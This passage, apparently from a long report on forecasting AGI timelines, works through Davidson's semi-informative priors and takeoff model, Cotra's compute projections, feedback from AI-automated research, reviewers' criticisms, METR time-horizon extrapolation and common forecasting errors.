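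Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, research compute and labour are substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for experiments at the scale of the best current systems needing more compute as those systems grow, they are complements. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model.

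Whitfill and colleagues' time-horizon forecast treats compute as the only limit on research. They explicitly assume that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. They say their model is accurate only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such a singularity begins.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute will matter more as AI agents make research labour cheap. If the two are good substitutes, millions of AI researchers could greatly accelerate progress with existing chips. If they are strong complements, the agents would soon run out of useful experiments they had the compute to run.

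### When AI does the research

So far, the forecaster has projected labour and compute first, then calculated the chance of AGI. That order no longer works if AI systems supply much of the research labour, because the growth of labour then depends on how capable AI has already become.

Jones's equation for research, dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ, shows what can happen. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives:

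growth rate of A = constant × A^φ

When AI researchers supply the labour, the sign of φ determines whether progress speeds up. If φ is positive, the growth rate rises as algorithms improve. If φ is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If φ is negative, growth slows, because each advance makes the next one harder by more than the extra AI labour can offset. When human researchers supplied the labour, φ only stretched or shrank the logarithmic axis.

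Progress accelerates only if doubling total research more than doubles efficiency, which in the earlier notation means s is above 1. If e is 0.5 and researcher-years grow 11% a year, s is 3.9. But if researcher-years have been growing 1.6-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI's staff, s is only 0.86. Errors in counting researchers, which mostly cancel out in an ordinary forecast, can therefore change whether this forecast shows acceleration.

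This calculation also favours acceleration, because it assumes that AI systems can do every part of the research and that labour can partly replace experiments. Until AI systems can do all of it, they will automate some tasks while people do the rest.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson modelled this intermediate period. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority.

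Davidson's model starts with a probability distribution over the compute that AGI would require with 2020 algorithms, centred on 10^36 FLOP. Better algorithms then reduce the amount that developers need. This framework comes from Cotra, who assumed steady trends in algorithms and hardware. Davidson instead makes both depend on research spending and on AI's contribution to research.

Effective compute in the largest run is the product of three quantities:

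effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates therefore add together. Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could perform 20% of tasks, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He considers a gap of anywhere from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

In a simple version without AI automation, effective compute initially grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth falls to 0.4 once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing the gap takes eight years. More detailed versions give different answers:

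| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| The same, with AI automation | 5 |
| Median when the inputs vary | 3 |

Automation accounts for the change from 12 years to 5, since those two versions treat human investment in the same way. The median is lower still for two reasons. If AGI needs relatively little compute, the gap can't be very large. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would already be speeding up research when the period begins. The results are very uncertain, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5.

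Automation has a modest effect at first because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI takes over 20% of research tasks at negligible cost, and people spread their time over the other 80%, research goes 1.25 times as fast. Automating 40% makes it 1.67 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Davidson's estimates of the overall speed-up are slightly higher, at about 1.3 times for 20% and 1.8 times for 40%.

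If growth stays at a third of an order of magnitude a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 12 years. If the growth rate instead doubles after each order of magnitude, the first takes three years, the second a year and a half, the third nine months and the fourth four and a half months, for a total of about 5.6 years.

Feedback therefore changes the forecast dates even when beliefs about the difficulty of AGI stay the same. Given the same distribution over AGI's compute requirements, Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043, while Cotra's framework gives 2053. Automation explains only part of the difference, because Davidson also allows for larger training budgets and for using large amounts of compute to run the finished systems.

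His forecast still depends on how difficult he thinks AGI is to develop. With a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, he gives about a 25% chance that the transition takes less than a year, but with a median of 10^31, the figure would be about 40%.

Davidson lists several reasons the feedback could be weaker. New researchers may need years of training, chip production is hard to expand, and companies may be slow to use AI in their own research. Developers may also slow down because of the risks. The model does not treat training data as a separate input, and it assumes that abilities improve smoothly as effective compute grows. It also assumes that enough compute would produce AGI with methods like today's, so anyone who doubts that should give some weight to a forecast with a much wider distribution.

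### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published another model with feedback in December 2025. The model focuses on research inside AI companies and separates writing code from deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste.

The model uses METR's time horizon to estimate when AI systems will be able to do all of a company's coding. Coding labour and experimental compute are imperfect substitutes, so unlimited coding labour speeds up research only until experiments become the bottleneck. AI systems with better research taste then accelerate progress by learning more from the same compute. Unlike Davidson's model, this one leaves out AI's effect on the design and production of chips, so nearly all the feedback comes through software.

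### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents each feedback loop as a chain of effects. For example, better AI makes researchers more productive, and more productive researchers make better AI. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the one before it. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

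Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises effective research by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in research improves AI by 1.2%. The product is 0.6, so an initial improvement of 1% leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total approaches 2.5%. The general formula is:

total improvement = initial improvement / (1 − product)

If the product were above 1, each round would bring a larger improvement than the one before, and progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it.

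A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, but are getting stronger. They also warn that AI systems might improve more at AI research benchmarks than at other valuable work. Progress towards AGI could then be slower than the benchmarks suggest, even with a strong loop, because Davidson's definition of AGI covers virtually all cognitive tasks. They list measurements that AI companies could feasibly publish, which would help because outsiders know few of these elasticities well.

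*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, which it calls a reproduction number. This number measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next.

In this model, crossing the threshold doesn't require any particular level of ability, and it may happen before anyone can see progress accelerate. Fast progress can also have other causes, such as rising budgets, so a forecaster can't infer strong feedback from speed alone. More direct evidence would include how much AI contributes to research, how well each improvement carries over to the next system, and how long a development cycle takes.

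As long as the loops stay below the threshold, a forecaster can treat feedback as faster growth in effective compute. The measured trend already includes some feedback, so only further strengthening should count. Suppose the product for algorithmic progress is 0.3 today and rises to 0.6. The multiplier, 1/(1 − product), then rises from 1.43 to 2.5, which makes algorithmic progress 1.75 times as fast.

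If algorithmic efficiency had been growing threefold a year, it would then grow 6.8-fold a year. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow by about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.2. In the log-uniform forecast from the previous section, this raises the chance of AGI in the next year from 6.1% to about 8%. If the product reached 1, the formula would no longer give a finite answer. The date of AGI would then depend mainly on when the product reached 1 and on how far progress could go before chips, data or experiments ran short.

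## Checking the forecasts against events and criticism

Davidson made his forecast with data up to 2020, so it can now be checked against several years of events. Such a forecast can fail because the inputs grow faster or slower than projected, or because AGI needs more or less of them than the distribution suggests. So far, only errors in the projected growth of inputs have shown up clearly.

### The compute projection

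Davidson's conservative, central and aggressive cases put the cost of the largest training run of 2036 at $100 million, $1 billion and $100 billion. The table compares these projections with the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025. The table's figures are in orders of magnitude.

| | Conservative, 2020–2036 | Central, 2020–2036 | Aggressive, 2020–2036 | GPT-3 to Grok 4, 2020–2025 |
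|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Compute per dollar | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |

In five years, developers achieved almost all the growth that the conservative case spread over sixteen. Most of the error was in spending, which rose about 110-fold in those five years, while the projection was 22-fold by 2036. Compute per dollar also rose faster than he assumed, about 15-fold instead of 4-fold, although the two cost estimates may not include the same expenses.

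Davidson had warned that $100 million was a cautious figure, because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. But the largest runs are also on course to reach the levels in his other cases earlier than he forecast. If they keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they will pass the central case's 2036 level in early 2027 and the aggressive case's 2036 level around the start of 2030.

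An error in the projection changes the date when developers reach a given amount of compute, but not the probability that this amount is enough. The next table applies his four versions of the compute forecast to the growth that has already happened.

| Version | AGI by 2036, conservative case | AGI somewhere between GPT-3's compute and Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 15% | 14% |
| Midpoint at evolution's compute | 13% | 13% |
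| Midpoint at a human lifetime's compute | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| Chance per doubling derived from researcher-years | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Average | 11% | 10% |

On average, these versions gave a 90% chance that developers would reach Grok 4's compute without AGI. If that has happened, it matches the forecasts but is weak evidence for them. Someone who started out equally confident in these versions and in a rival that gave AGI a 50% chance over the same range should then assign these versions a 64% probability and the rival 36%.

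Restarting the calculation from 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 gives an average 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if growth slows sharply after 2030, and 21% if it stays at fivefold a year. Davidson's original averages were similar, at 11% for his conservative case and 20% for his aggressive case, but they covered sixteen years rather than ten.

The projection of researcher-years is harder to check, because nobody has a consistent count of AI researchers since 2020. It also matters less. At the projected 11% annual growth, his formula gives a 2.6% chance of AGI from 2021 to 2025. If growth had jumped to 21%, the chance would have been 4.7%, so five years without AGI is unsurprising at either rate.

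### Cotra's projections

Davidson took his projection of compute prices and his upper figure for spending from Cotra's draft report on biological anchors, so the same data help to check her forecast. Her price projection has held up reasonably well. A hundredfold fall in price over 16 years is about 1.33-fold a year, a little slower than the recent 1.49-fold annual improvement in AI chips.

The larger error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, a three- to sixfold saving over five years. Several recent estimates suggest a threefold saving each year, or more than 200-fold over five years. The difference is over one and a half orders of magnitude in five years and grows by about a third of an order of magnitude each year. Part of this difference may not apply to AGI, because the estimates measure how much less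 compute developers need to match abilities that models already have.

Yudkowsky faults the attempt to derive AGI's compute requirement from the brain at all, while Cotra later doubted her own assumption that developers would have to train systems mostly on long tasks. Both points concern how much compute AGI requires, which cannot be checked until someone builds it. Her assumed rate of algorithmic progress can already be compared with data, and correcting it alone would make her forecast dates earlier.

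### Years without AGI

Davidson recognised that someone looking at the AI systems of 2021 might rule out AGI for the next five years. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

Most of this drop comes from having fewer years left in the forecast period, rather than from the five years without AGI. In the researcher-year version, the chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 is 16k/(299 + 80k), where k compares the growth of AI research with that of a typical field. Given no AGI by the end of 2025, the chance becomes 11k/(299 + 80k), which is 11/16 of the earlier figure. At 11% growth, it falls from 8.0% to 5.5%, while the chance for the next single year falls only from 0.54% to 0.52%. The further fall in the combined estimate depends on how compute grows within the period and how the weights on the different versions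 change.

The 4.6% also relies on the old compute projection. Suppose 2026 ends without AGI and a forecaster reruns the central case with Grok 4's compute and updates the weights. The chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 is then about 5% if compute growth slows after 2030 and 7% if it doesn't. Faster compute growth has therefore made up for much of the time that has passed.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

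These updates all assume that AGI has not arrived, which some people dispute in 2026. Whether it has depends on the definition. Davidson's is demanding, since it requires AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

OpenAI's agents still needed frequent human help in August 2026 and do not seem to have met this standard. Davidson's examples of tasks that AI was far from matching in 2021 included running a company and doing scientific research, both of which require planning over months or years. A high benchmark score can't settle the question, because benchmarks cover a small sample of tasks and their scores often leave out the cost.

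"As well as any human" requires matching the best people in each field. Someone with a more lenient definition, which asks only for the standard of a typical office worker, might reasonably conclude that AGI came earlier. "Virtually any" is vague, so readers could disagree about whether a system that failed at one task in twenty meets the definition.

Davidson admits that his method is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. He set the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with broad classes of ambitious technology, and those comparisons look much the same whether AGI has to match a typical worker or the best one, even though the two milestones could arrive years apart.

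Even with the actual growth of compute, the central case gave only about a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2026. Anyone who concludes that AGI has arrived should therefore count this as evidence for higher first-trial probabilities. With researcher-years as the input, a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 per calendar year gave AGI a 5.5% chance of arriving in those six years, compared with 1.3% for 1 in 1,000. The forecaster has to use the same definition of AGI throughout, because counting failures under a strict definition and success under a lenient one would make the comparison meaningless.

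### The outside reviews

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed Davidson's report. Halpern called it the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. He thought its central figure was as reasonable as any other single number, but he would not have bet money on it.

Halpern mainly objected to expressing a probability as a single number. A coin you know is fair and a coin you know nothing about both get a 50% chance of heads, but you would be far more confident in the first figure. Davidson considers many distributions but averages them, which hides how much they differ. Halpern would keep the whole set, give each distribution a weight, and choose the action that minimizes the worst weighted regret, where regret is the loss from not having chosen the best action.

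Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted distributions imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Investing has an expected value of 3/5, compared with 1 for not investing, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone who follows Halpern's rule does invest.

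He agreed that the choice of rule matters, but said that comparing rules would require a much larger project, listing possible actions and their value under different arrival dates. He had wanted to start with the simplest version. That is a fair reason for the report's scope, but its result is hard to act on because his low and high cases differ by a factor of 18. A decision that depends on whether the chance exceeds 5% would be different in each case, so anyone quoting the 8% average should include the range.

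Halpern also worried about events that change the chance of success. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate after each one. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. He suspected that ten clever people would think of many more factors. Davidson accepted that he had probably missed some and described his results as one perspective on the question.

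Hájek and Strasser also wanted Davidson to use more than one probability distribution, and they thought his reported numbers were too precise. He gives many results to two significant figures but says only the first is meaningful. The two philosophers also helped him conclude that a forecaster should use fewer virtual successes if AGI loosely resembles several very different classes of project.

Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by complaining about presentation. Ideally, he writes, the abstract and introduction of a mathematical paper state its assumptions and conclusions clearly enough that a trusting reader can skip the rest. Otherwise readers have to hunt for assumptions throughout the text. The complaint fits parts of Davidson's report. His 15% figure for compute averages the $100 million and $100 billion cases, but the compute versions in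 his final estimate assume $1 billion, and one table labelled $100 million covers the $100 billion case. Davidson does list the final inputs together in an appendix and provide an online calculator for changing them.

A reader later argued that anyone who agreed with the reviews would not use the report to guide decisions. Davidson disagreed about two of the reviews. He said that Halpern, Hájek and Strasser had objected to excessive precision and to the use of one probability measure, not to the estimate being too high or too low. This is true, but a funder also needs to know how reliable the estimate is.

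### What a "first trial" means

Other readers object that AGI research never had an identifiable first trial, and that early attempts at an invention have almost no chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however hard they worked. By the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy could make short-lived electric lamps, and dozens of designs existed before Thomas Edison's became cheap and durable enough for mass production. On this view, the chance of success stays near zero until the necessary materials and knowledge exist, then rises quickly.

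Defenders answer that Edison found his filament by testing thousands of materials, each with a similar chance of working. Critics reply that this testing was a short period at the end of a much longer effort. Both can be right, because a constant chance of success may describe the search once a solution is close but not the century of work before that.

Davidson replies that the trials are a convenience. He chose 1 in 300 because it gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research, so the calculation doesn't depend on what happened in 1956 or on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. One could drop the trials and assume the resulting distribution over years, labour or compute directly.

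This deals with the meaning of "first trial" but not with the shape of the curve, which he addresses using models with several required tasks. When he held the chance of success within a century constant, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early decades to later ones.

The result changes if the forecaster instead fixes a low chance of success over 500 years. AGI could then be so hard, and require so many separate achievements, that it has almost no chance of being developed in the first hundred years. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to be confident that AGI is this hard, but he gives the possibility some weight and includes it in his 10% for AGI being impossible. The light-bulb argument therefore lowers the forecast only for someone who believes AGI is as far off today as the light bulb was in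 ancient Greece.

Another objection is that the same method would give an absurdly high chance of finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would differ because alchemists started much earlier, hardly anyone works on the problem now, no serious scientific field has made it a central aim, and the stone is more likely than AGI to be impossible.

A better answer would be to test the method on past predictions. He suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how many arrived. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, for instance, about seven of fifty such technologies should have arrived within 50 years. He leaves this test for future research. Without it, there is little evidence that the probabilities are well calibrated, since AGI can provide only one result.

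### How much the choice of distribution matters

Davidson claims that, under comparable assumptions, another distribution would change his estimate by less than a factor of two. His own compute results differ by slightly more than that. With a $100 million run, the log-uniform version gives 15% and the version derived from researcher-years gives 7.0%.

These versions also start counting at different levels and make different assumptions about difficulty, so they don't directly contradict him. A fairer test compares a beta-geometric and a log-uniform distribution with the same floor, 10^21 FLOP, and the same probability that AGI needs less than 10^41 FLOP. The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036 with a $100 million run, given no AGI by 2020.

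| Probability that AGI needs less than 10^41 FLOP | Beta-geometric | Log-uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 9% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 31% | 15% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 42% | 17% | 2.5 |

The claim holds in the first row and fails in the other two, where the beta-geometric distribution runs into its known trouble with ceilings.

The outcome therefore depends on which belief the forecaster holds constant. Two distributions will usually agree fairly well about the next three orders of magnitude if they agree on the chance of success in the next one, but may not if they agree only about a distant ceiling. The factor of two is a reasonable guide for a forecaster who starts from the record of other technologies, but not for one who starts from a biological upper bound.

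### Extrapolating abilities instead of inputs

Davidson says his method is much less useful when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving. Nobody would use it to predict when the number of transistors on a chip will pass some threshold, because that number has followed a fairly steady trend.

The case that people can measure progress towards AGI is stronger now than it was in 2021. METR's time horizon compares systems released years apart on a scale with a practical meaning. Other researchers have combined many benchmarks into a single index. These measures also record partial progress, which the threshold model leaves out.

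Suppose that the best agents complete 16-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. The table shows how long they would take to reach longer horizons if the horizon doubled every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, or every 89 days, as it has since 2024. In the last column, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 7 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
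|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 0.8 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 1.7 years | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |
| Ten working years | 2.5 years | 6.0 years | 3.9 years |

Raising the required horizon from a month to ten years multiplies it by 120 but delays the forecast date by only two to four years. By comparison, the compute distributions span up to 20 orders of magnitude. If AGI corresponds to a horizon between a month and ten years, extrapolating the horizon trend gives a much narrower range of dates than forecasting from inputs can.

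The main uncertainty is whether any particular time horizon or index score would show that a system can do virtually every cognitive task, and no one has established that one would. The tests have to use tasks that researchers can define and score, which may be easier to automate than work with unclear goals. The tests also become less informative once systems can do nearly all the tasks. A system that succeeds half the time may also be far too unreliable to replace a person.

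The trend itself is also uncertain. The predicted wait for a given horizon differs by a factor of 2.4 depending on whether the trend line starts in 2019 or 2024, and a slowdown in compute growth could lengthen it further. Forecasters also still don't know what horizon AGI requires, so they need a distribution over it and have good reason to spread that distribution over a logarithmic scale.

An accelerating curve can hide this uncertainty. In the last column of the table, the waiting times add up to less than 5.9 years however many doublings are needed, so the assumed acceleration guarantees an early date. Even an agent that started with a horizon of 15 milliseconds would reach one working year in 5.6 years, only two and a half years later than one that started with 16 hours. Critics raised this problem about the timelines model behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. One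 of the model's creators agreed that the write-up should have made the acceleration more prominent.

Measured abilities deserve more weight than the 2021 forecast gave them, especially for the next few years, but the prior is still useful. A forecaster can start with the updated central case, say a 7% chance of AGI within ten years, and estimate how many times more likely the observed progress would be if AGI were that close than if it weren't. A multiplier of five raises the chance to 27%, while a multiplier of fifty raises it to 79% and leaves the starting figure with much less influence. People who disagree about what the tests measure will choose very different multipliers, but starting from the prior at least lets them see how much of their forecast comes from that judgment.

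### Common errors

Some mistakes push a forecast in a predictable direction. Except for the third, which uses calendar years, the examples below use the log-uniform compute forecast with bounds of 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP and 20% of the probability above the upper bound.

| Error | Effect on the chance of AGI soon | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting better algorithms in both the requirement and the input | Too high | 6.1% for next year instead of 3.6% |
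| Extending recent growth past its limits | Too high, mainly for later years | 36% over ten years instead of 20% |
| Counting failures from too early a start | Too low | 0.22% by 2036 instead of 4.2% |
| Setting the ceiling too low | Too high | 10.3% for next year with a ceiling of 10^31 FLOP |
| Setting the ceiling too high | Too low | 2.2% for next year with a ceiling of 10^51 FLOP |

Double-counting is easy to miss because both halves of the calculation can look correct. The opposite mistake, comparing a requirement based on old methods with raw FLOP, makes AGI look too distant.

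The third example counts every year since 5000 BC as a full trial. Giving ancient years less weight brings the estimate back up to about 3%. Starting too late raises the estimate because it discards real failures. For researcher-years, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises Davidson's central estimate from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

A forecaster who sets a ceiling on the compute AGI could require, with no probability above it, is certain of AGI by the date the largest training run reaches that ceiling. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, it will reach 10^31 FLOP in early 2033, 10^35 in late 2038 and 10^41 in mid-2047. The choice of ceiling may therefore reflect a date the forecaster had already chosen. Forecasters should work out the date their ceiling implies before they run the model, and justify the ceiling without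 referring to when they expect AGI.
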